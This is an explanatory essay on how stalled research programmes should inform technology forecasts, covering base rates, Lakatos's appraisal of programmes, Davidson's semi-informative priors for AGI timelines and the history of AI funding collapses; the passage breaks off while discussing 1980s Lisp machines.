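# Stalled Research as Evidence in Forecasting Transformative Technologies

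## What a stalled research programme is and how forecasters use the past

Research aimed at a large technological change often stops for years or decades before anyone knows whether the technology is possible. Forecasters of transformative technologies, those that would change economies and daily life as much as electricity or the computer did, have to decide what to infer from such a stop. It may be a sign that the technology is impossible, or only that the money ran out or some necessary part did not exist yet.

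Two lines of computing research from the same decades stalled, and only one recovered. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, lost most of their researchers and funding around 1970 but later became the basis of nearly all modern artificial intelligence. Magnetic bubble memory stored data as tiny magnetised regions in a thin film. Bell Labs developed it from the late 1960s, and by 1980 Intel, Texas Instruments and other firms were selling it as a likely successor to the disk drive. Most of these firms stopped selling it within a few years, and the technology never returned.

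A forecaster in 1980 who ranked bubble memory and neural networks by money, products on sale and engineers' confidence would have put bubble memory far ahead. Some better evidence was available, because the price of ordinary computer chips had been falling for well over a decade and anyone could follow the trend. Cheaper chips undercut bubble memory and eventually gave neural networks the computing power they lacked. But hardly anyone in 1980 knew how much computing power neural networks needed, or how well they would work once they had it, so the trend would have settled bubble memory's prospects but not those of neural networks.

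### Terms

A research programme is a sustained effort by many people to reach one technical goal using one family of methods. The goal is the technology people want, such as electricity from nuclear fusion. A route is one way of reaching it, such as the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot fuel in place with magnets. If one route fails, the goal may still be reachable by another.

A programme has stalled when its main measure of progress has stopped improving, whether or not people still work on it. It is dormant when almost nobody works or publishes on it any more. The difference matters because a stalled programme with a thousand staff still yields new evidence every year about how hard the route is, while a dormant one yields none. A revival is renewed funding, work or results on a programme that had stalled. A revival does not by itself count as a success, because enthusiasm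 alone can bring funding back.

### The outside view and the inside view

Governments and firms have forecast technology systematically since the Second World War, and many of their methods use evidence from the past. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes several. Trend extrapolation extends a historical series into the future. Substitution analysis fits an S-shaped growth curve to a technology's record to estimate when it is near maturity and likely to give way to a newer one. Neither method helps much with a stalled programme, because extrapolating a flat trend only predicts more of the same, and a forecaster cannot tell from the curve whether a technology has matured or got stuck before it ever worked. The National Academies also warn that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces behind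 a trend change, as they do when a missing component arrives or a sponsor leaves.

Forecasting by analogy suits the problem better. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure in which at least five experts list as many similar past cases as they can, then rate how closely each one resembles the current case. A rule set in advance turns the ratings into a forecast, for example by using the outcome of the highest-rated case. Setting the rule first makes it harder to pick a precedent because it gives the answer one wants.

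In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to a similar idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the members privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and the book was never used.

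The two-year guesses came from what Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view, reasoning from the particular case and how it works. Fox's recollections gave the outside view, in which the forecaster starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that look similar, and finds its base rate, which is how often or how fast those cases succeeded. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for details of the new case. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that forecasts were over-optimistic because decision makers neglected such past cases, tending to treat each problem as unique and to anchor on their own plans. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to add reference classes to their usual methods and recommended them for non-routine projects.

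Kahneman calls the accuracy of the textbook forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He argues instead that a big project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too unlikely to plan for one by one, and that the record of similar projects includes their combined effect. The method works if the forecaster chooses the class of similar projects well.

Fox knew several teams that had done nearly the same job, but choosing a reference class for a stalled technology is hard. A forecaster in 1975 could have placed neural networks among computing methods with a published proof of their limits, or among young fields that had promised too much too early, and the two classes may recover at different rates. The outside view is strongest when the same causes operate in the old cases and the new one. The inside view can beat it when forecasters understand the mechanism well and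 have few precedents. For example, engineers had understood since the 1970s that certain physical effects would make it hard to keep raising processor clock speeds. Simple extrapolation worked for decades, but the rise stopped around 2004.

Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped with recent AI as well. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, but it is unclear whether that caused their error, since the experts may simply have known more.

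Survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that succeeded or left a record, can also distort base rates. Anyone who estimates the chance of a comeback from well-known examples will probably put it too high, because those examples leave out lines of work that were abandoned with little notice.

### Four causes of a stall

Research programmes stall for four main reasons:

- The goal or the route is physically unworkable. Alchemists could never have turned lead into gold with furnaces and acids, because no chemical reaction changes one element into another.
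- An enabling technology, something developed elsewhere that the programme needs, is missing. George Cayley worked out the principles of the fixed-wing aeroplane around 1800, a century before engines were light enough to power one.
- Sponsors or researchers withdrew their effort for reasons of money, politics or reputation. Soviet authorities suppressed Mendelian genetics in 1948, and it recovered in the 1960s after they changed course.
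- A rival route met the need first. Hard disks and ordinary memory chips took the market that bubble memory was meant for.

If a route to a goal breaks a law of physics, more years and more money will not make it work, and a forecaster should put its chance of success close to zero and keep it there. The goal may still be reachable by another route. Alchemists could not make gold by chemical means, but physicists have since made it from other elements in particle accelerators, in amounts far too small to sell.

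When a research programme has stalled for lack of an enabling technology, forecasters need to predict when that technology will arrive. In 1880, someone trying to predict when powered flight would be achieved would have learned more from the weight of engines per horsepower than from the number of crashed aeroplanes. Once the missing component exists, progress can be quick, since the rest of the design may be ready. But the programme may lack something else too. The Wright brothers, for example, needed a way to control their aircraft as well as an engine.

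When a programme stalls because people stopped working on it, the idle years don't count as failures. A programme that had five years of serious work followed by thirty of neglect has roughly five years of evidence against it. The forecast then depends largely on whether sponsors will return, which technical knowledge is of limited use in predicting. A political ban, for example, can end in a year or last a generation.

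When a rival route has met the need, the goal has been reached, but the losing route may still be workable. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century and returned in large numbers about a hundred years later, when batteries were better and governments wanted lower emissions.

All four look much the same from outside, because the measure of progress stops rising in each. They can also occur together. Sponsors often withdraw money because they have come to believe that a route is unworkable, and they may be right, wrong or premature. Neural networks in the 1970s lacked money, computing power and good training methods all at once. A forecaster usually has to consider several explanations and estimate how likely each one is.

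### Lakatos and Feyerabend on abandoning a programme

Around 1970, philosophers of science argued over when it is reasonable to give up on a line of research. Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged science by whole programmes instead of single theories. Each programme has a "hard core" of central claims, which its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when observations conflict with the programme's predictions. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the law of gravitation and checked their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or proposed a planet that nobody had yet seen.

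Every programme has unexplained results at every stage, so Lakatos did not think their existence alone counted for much. He asked whether revisions to the theory led to anything new. In a progressive programme, the revised theories predict unexpected facts, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate a comet's return from a short stretch of its path, and the comet came back after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, the revisions only accommodate facts already known, or the new predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a further symptom, from his criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which researchers end up solving only problems they created while working on the original one, and so look busy while drifting further from their aim.

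Lakatos wrote about theories, but his distinction also applies fairly well to engineering programmes, which aim at a working device. Some engineers meet the milestones they announced in advance, while others explain each miss afterwards and redefine the milestone.

He was lenient about time. New programmes "may take decades before they get off the ground", and one that has fallen behind may still recover. Paul Feyerabend argued in his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist* that the standard therefore has practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But he thought any limit was open to the objection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Researchers either do not know when to apply the standard, or they apply it on a date that may end a programme shortly before it would have recovered.

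An episode in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports his view. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next. The younger groups were the children and grandchildren of the older ones, so heredity could not explain the gap, and the environmental programme pulled ahead of its rival.

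Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. Calling a programme degenerating describes its record so far. Researchers may rationally stay with it, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how poor that record is; "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But Lakatos also gave advice, writing that journal editors should refuse these researchers' papers and research foundations should refuse them money. He allowed that such decisions take common sense and should be open to appeal.

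This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reply. A foundation that refuses to fund a stalled programme can make it dormant, and it then has little chance to produce the results that would overturn the verdict. But if an appraisal never leads to action, Feyerabend's complaint applies again. He compared such a standard to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden find no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and regard the problem as still open.

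The lack of a fixed date for giving up on a research programme matters less to a forecaster than to a foundation, which has to decide by some date whether to fund it. A forecaster can lower a probability a little with each missed milestone and raise it again after a success. Lakatos's reply does require an honest record of what researchers predicted in advance and what they then delivered.

Lakatos pointed out that such a score has limits. He wrote that no theory of rationality will explain why Mendelian genetics disappeared in the Soviet Union, and that explaining it requires political history. A programme can also score poorly when it is merely early. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed, in effect, that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements went against the idea for about a century, with chlorine, for example, coming out at roughly 35.5. Physicists then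 found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemists' purification methods had never separated.

The score also doesn't give a probability. Lakatos conceded that a further "inductive principle" must be posited to connect success by his rules with closeness to the truth. A forecaster who takes degeneration as a sign of eventual failure therefore has to estimate how strong a sign it is from how often programmes with equally poor records recovered in the past. Many of the cases needed to calculate this base rate were never written up.

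## How far years of failure should lower a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know how often stalled research recovers can still work out how much a run of failures should lower an earlier estimate. The reduction depends heavily on the forecaster's initial beliefs and is often smaller than one might expect after decades of disappointment.

### The searched desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students a puzzle about a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. The students had to estimate the chance that the letter was in the desk, or that it was in the next drawer.

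The chances are easiest to work out by adding two imaginary locked drawers, which stand for everywhere outside the desk. The letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten drawers, eight of which open, so the chance that it is in the desk starts at 80% and the chance for each drawer starts at 10%. After one empty drawer, seven of the remaining nine open, so the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises to 1/9, or 11%. After four empty drawers, the chances are 67% and 17%. After seven, only one drawer that opens is left, so both chances are 33%.

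With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. This is because each empty drawer rules out one place, which makes every remaining place more likely, both inside the desk and outside it. If the desk has n drawers and the letter is in it with starting probability L, the chance that the letter is in the desk after i empty drawers is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − iL).

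None of the 61 students who tried the original puzzle got the numbers right, and only 12 got both directions right. Some kept their estimate at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten percentage points for each empty drawer, which leaves 10% before the last drawer instead of 33%. Technology forecasters can make the same mistakes, either by repeating an old estimate after decades without results or by lowering it in proportion to the time elapsed. Falk and colleagues suspected that statistics lessons were partly to blame. Students learn that past coin flips don't affect the next one, and they apply the lesson to a search, where past failures do carry information. When the researchers drew the two locked drawers for another 54 students, a third of them answered correctly, but none could then solve an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus.

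If every drawer takes the same effort to open, anyone who thought the first one worth opening has slightly more reason to open each later one. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) prove a related result for a researcher who chooses in each period among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the researcher does best to continue until they find the innovation, which may never happen. So if sensible people are still working on a problem, that is only weak evidence that they will solve it.

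The chance for the next drawer rises only because the searcher knows how many drawers there are and never opens one twice. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and picks one at random each time. After seven failed tries, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to under 8%. Much research is more like her search. Thomas Edison's staff could at least cross off each failure when they tested thousands of plant materials as lamp filaments, but researchers who don't know how many approaches to a problem exist cannot tell what share of them they have tried.

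### Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day, or trial, has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If something has not happened in n trials, his rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next trial.

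Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

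He thought this far too high, because somebody using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% probability of arriving within a year and a 91% probability of arriving within ten. The result also depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year probability becomes 99%.

His remedy was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort, instead of fixing it at one half. If it is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

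1/(N + n).

The chance of failing on the first trial is (N − 1)/N, on the second N/(N + 1), and so on. Multiplied together, these fractions cancel as before, and the chance of seeing n failures in a row is

(N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The second formula equals one half when n is N − 1, so a forecaster who chooses N = 100 is giving even odds of success within 99 years.

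Years of failure lower a forecast much less if the forecaster expected a long wait. With N = 2, 64 failed years cut the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66. With N = 300, they cut it from 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth.

A forecaster using the model has three more choices to make, about virtual successes, the start date and what counts as a trial.

**Virtual successes** express how confident the forecaster is in the first-trial probability. Someone who starts at 1/100 with one virtual success reasons as if they had already seen one success in 100 trials. With ten virtual successes, they reason as if they had seen ten in 1,000, so new failures lower their estimate less. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. Starting from 1/100, 50 failures lower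 the chance to 1/105 if v is 10, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. A higher value would make sense if many close precedents had all taken about the same amount of time.

**The start date** is the point before which failure is almost no evidence about later chances. With N = 100, a start date of 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 12%. One could even start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work, which gives 0.22%. But that last figure is based on counting a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials, and the chance by 2036 came to between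 4% and 5%.

**The trial** can be a year or an amount of research input. Davidson defined it as a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He chose percentages because he did not know even roughly how much effort the goal would take. If it could take anywhere from a thousand to a million researcher-years, going from 1,000 to 2,000 covers about as much of the uncertainty as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

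For a stalled programme, this choice can matter more than the other two. Suppose a programme received 1,000 researcher-years of work before it went dormant. If ten people resume it, their first year adds 1% to the total and counts as one trial. If 500 people resume it, their first year counts as about 41 trials.

### The possibility that the goal is impossible

The formulas so far assume that enough trials would eventually succeed. A forecaster can allow for the goal being physically impossible by giving that some probability at the start and raising it as failures accumulate. The chance of n failures is 1 if the goal is impossible and (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n) if it is possible. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the failures are if the goal is impossible.

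Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the goal is impossible, or odds of 1 to 4. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures is 1/65 if the goal is possible, so the likelihood ratio is 65. The odds become 65 to 4, and the probability that the goal is impossible rises to 94%. With N = 100, the chance of 64 failures if the goal is possible is 99/163, or 61%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.65. The odds become 1.65 to 4, and the probability rises to 29%.

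The table applies this to AGI, again starting at 20%. The first row follows from Laplace's rule, and the others are Davidson's figures.

| First-trial probability | Impossible, after 64 failed years | Success in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% |

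The top and bottom rows give almost the same forecast for opposite reasons. A forecaster who started at 1/1000 expected a long wait and has learned little from 64 failures. One who started at 1/2 expected quick success and is now nearly convinced that the goal is out of reach. Early enthusiasts can therefore end up more pessimistic than people who were cautious all along, even if both groups reason well.

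Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 could not by itself justify a very low forecast. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought, before the research began, that it would most likely take hundreds or thousands of years. The table supports his conclusion except for people who initially expected success within a few years.

The forecaster also has to decide whether the 20% refers to the goal or to one route to it, since failures on one route are weaker evidence against a goal that has other routes.

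### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson counts only years of sustained research as trials, because a year in which nobody worked on a problem is not a failed attempt to solve it. This makes little difference to his own forecast for AI, since some people worked on AI in every year after 1956. For many stalled programmes, excluding the idle years changes the forecast a good deal.

Sponsors funded a hypothetical programme for 20 years and then dropped it for 40. A forecaster gave it a 1/20 chance of success in its first year and a 20% chance of being impossible. The table compares counting all 60 years as failures with counting only the 20 in which anyone worked on it.

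| | All 60 years | 20 funded years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this many failures, if possible | 19/79 = 24% | 19/39 = 49% |
| Probability that the goal is impossible | 51% | 34% |
| Chance of success in the next funded year | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Chance of success in the next ten funded years | 5.5% | 13% |

To get the chance of success in the next funded year, the forecaster multiplies the probability that the goal is possible by 1/(N + n). Counting every year gives 49% × 1/80, or about 0.6%, and counting only the funded years gives 66% × 1/40, or about 1.7%. Including the forty idle years therefore makes success look nearly three times less likely than the record warrants, and lowers the probability that the goal is possible from 66% to 49%.

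Dormant years may deserve some weight, since people in neighbouring fields sometimes find an answer by accident. If each dormant year counts as a tenth of a funded year, the probability that the technology is impossible is 36% and the chance of success in the next funded year is 1.5%, both close to the figures for funded years alone. The sponsors' decision to leave can also be evidence if they left because an experiment had gone badly. The forecaster should then count that experiment once, rather than add a failure for every year in which nobody repeated it.

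These figures are chances of success per year of work. To forecast a date, one also has to estimate whether and when anyone will fund the work. A programme with a 13% chance of success over ten funded years, and a 50% chance of ever getting that funding, has about a 6.5% chance of success overall.

### Does each trial really have the same chance?

Critics of this kind of model object that no real invention has a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric lamp however long they tried, but by the 1870s several people were close to a practical one. The chance usually stays near zero until the necessary parts and knowledge exist, then climbs steeply. On this view, no first trial can be identified either, so the number that most affects the forecast doesn't correspond to anything.

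The complaint about the first trial is the easier one to answer, because forecasters don't have to judge that trial directly. They can estimate the chance of success over a longer period and calculate the first-trial probability from it. For example, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years gives N = 181 with yearly trials and N = 2,161 with monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, both versions give a 1/245 chance of success in the following year.

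Davidson concedes that a constant chance is unrealistic, but says the model describes a forecaster's uncertainty about how much total effort the goal will take, and that one could express the same uncertainty without mentioning trials. To see how much the assumption mattered, he built a second model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In this model, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. He set both models to give the same probability of success within 100 years, and after about 50 years their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two.

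This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps are left, because the second model allows that only one might remain. Under Laplace's rule the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%, but if AGI needs three independent breakthroughs and researchers know that all three are still missing, the chance is 20% cubed, or about 0.8%. Davidson calls his defence of the simpler model inconclusive.

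The objection is therefore strongest when a programme has stalled for lack of a known component, as powered flight did before light engines. The forecaster can then move the start date to the year the component arrives.

The model also lowers the chance of success on the next trial after every failure, whereas in the desk example that chance rises. Which is right depends on whether the forecaster knows where the search must end. Davidson gives an example based on the computation needed to develop AGI. His range ran from about 10²¹ operations, the amount needed to run a human brain for two weeks, to about 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. He spread 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten in between and left 20% for anything higher. This is like a desk with twenty drawers, each starting at 4%. AI developers had searched nearly three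 of them by 2020, and each further failure would make the next factor of ten more likely to be enough. He calculated a 15% or 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how much developers spent. Few stalled programmes have a defensible upper limit, and the limit here is speculative.

### The forecasts for artificial general intelligence

For his own forecast, Davidson chose first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He drew them from several reference classes and gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. His examples were all successes, and he tried to correct for this. He considered his evidence for the range fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

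When he measured trials in calendar years, his central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Measuring them in researcher-years raised it to 8%, because the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole, so the field was getting through trials unusually fast. Measuring them in computation gave 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a later start date. After combining the three and setting aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

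By November 2026, forecasters who used evidence from AI research itself had reached very different numbers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. They expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is close to Davidson's AGI but requires greater ability.

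The biggest influence on them was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a figure at under 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely moved.

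The gap between the two forecasts comes mostly from the evidence they use. Davidson deliberately left out everything about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. Spread evenly over 16 years, his 8% is about 0.5% a year. To raise a single-year forecast from 0.5% to between 35% and 65%, a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 100 to 370. Evidence that strong is more likely to come from several years of measured progress than from one report, and the AI Futures Project's forecast was already far above 0.5% before METR published its estimate.

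In 2021 Davidson expected the evidence he had left out to lower his near-term figures, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same kind of evidence strongly supported raising them. He had also warned that his method is of little use when the evidence it omits is reliable and informative, just as nobody needs a base rate for the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date. AI produced such evidence every month in 2026. A dormant programme produces hardly any, so its forecast must depend much more on the first-trial probability and an accurate count of the work done.

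## Artificial intelligence: two funding collapses and the return of neural networks

Sponsors have sharply cut their support for artificial intelligence twice, from about 1966 to 1974 and from about 1987 to 1993, in periods researchers call AI winters. Each time, sponsors were disappointed by the approaches they had funded and lost faith in the goal as well. Funding for neural networks, the approach that eventually worked, had become scarce before the first winter was fully under way.

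### The early forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal gave the field its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also thought that a group of ten could make a significant advance on at least one of the main problems, such as the use of language, in one summer.

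Allen Newell and Herbert Simon soon had a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of logic. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

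A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it would take ten. Chess programs had improved fairly steadily in between, including during both winters. A sponsor who checked Simon's forecast in 1967 would have seen that it had failed, but a plot of the programs' playing strength would have shown that the research was late, not stalled.

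### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first branch of artificial intelligence to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English, and American defence and intelligence agencies then paid for about a decade of research. By 1963 the agencies wanted an outside opinion, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs.

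*Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) gives two possible reasons to support machine translation research. It could be challenging science relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had funded the research mostly for the second reason, so it studied whether they needed more translation at all and found that they did not. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

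Machine translation also compared badly with human translation, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996). The Air Force took 109 days to deliver a document through its machine translation system, mostly because of correction and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation. The committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

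Some of the committee's evidence was weaker. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the committee quoted at length from one who disliked it. It also printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text. The comparison is poor evidence of how much progress was made between 1954 and 1966, though it shows how misleading the original demonstration had been.

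The committee estimated that the government had spent $20 million on the field over ten years. Hutchins thinks the true figure was closer to $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. American government support then largely stopped for about twenty years. A few projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. Its co-director, Winfred Lehmann, recalls that the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to the subject until 1985, when it co-sponsored a conference. He calls the funding cut abrupt in *Machine Translation Resurrected*. Other projects had ended before the committee reported, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963.

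Pierce's committee wanted research on language to continue, and he recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. Officials had asked him for this statement because they feared that sponsors who read only the report would cut that work as well as machine translation. In the journal *Science*, Nelson (1967) presented the report as a victory for "plain untransistorized man". According to Hutchins, the public and most scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, which went well beyond the committee's judgement that it would not soon pay for itself.

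### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted help with a growing number of applications for AI research. He chose an outsider, the Cambridge hydrodynamicist James Lighthill (McCarthy, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*). Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey, with replies from four other scientists, in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

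He sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of chemicals. Category B, which he called building robots, covered machines and programs that imitated general human abilities such as solving common-sense problems. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He found respectable progress in categories A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for, and very little in category B.

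Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows far faster and soon exceeds what any computer can search. In chess, a typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility must do roughly 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. Lighthill reported that attempts to prove theorems by general logical search had failed for the same reason.

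He thought the only remedy was for programmers to supply human knowledge about the particular problem, so that the program could ignore most possibilities. The best chess programs did this with a human-written formula for evaluating positions, and they played at the level of an English county club player. He concluded that the intelligence in such programs was human and that the computer contributed mainly speed. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

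The argument is sound for programs that search blindly, but it does not rule out a program that learns which possibilities to ignore. Lighthill considered learning and found that it worked in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He had less reason to dismiss learning in general, because Arthur Samuel had already written a draughts program that got better at evaluating positions by playing. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

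Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected to the categories. He argued that category B was basic research with its own clear aim, to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it.

Lighthill's survey severely damaged confidence in AI among British academics and their main funder for almost a decade. Britain's next major effort followed a review in 1982. In the United States, Congress had already required military agencies to show that the research they funded had a direct military use. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ended its five-year programme on speech understanding in 1976 and did not replace it. By then Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, one of the programs ARPA had funded, could recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

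Lighthill predicted dates better than his opponents did. Scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported a general view that nobody would build broad systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, which proved correct. He was less accurate about particular tasks. He thought that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading more than a tenth of American cheques. He also declined to base any advice on what might happen after 2000, so his survey was no evidence against the goal in the longer run, even if he was right about everything before then.

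### Expert systems and the second collapse

Lighthill had praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, because its designers had given it so much detailed knowledge of chemistry. The AI industry of the 1980s took the same approach. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if–then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known commercial example, XCON, checked customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and chose the parts needed to complete them. Estimates of the savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year. Industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to more than a billion by the late 1980s.

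Many developers wrote these programs in Lisp, a programming language that ordinary computers of the time ran slowly. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, computers designed for the language, usually for more than $50,000 each.

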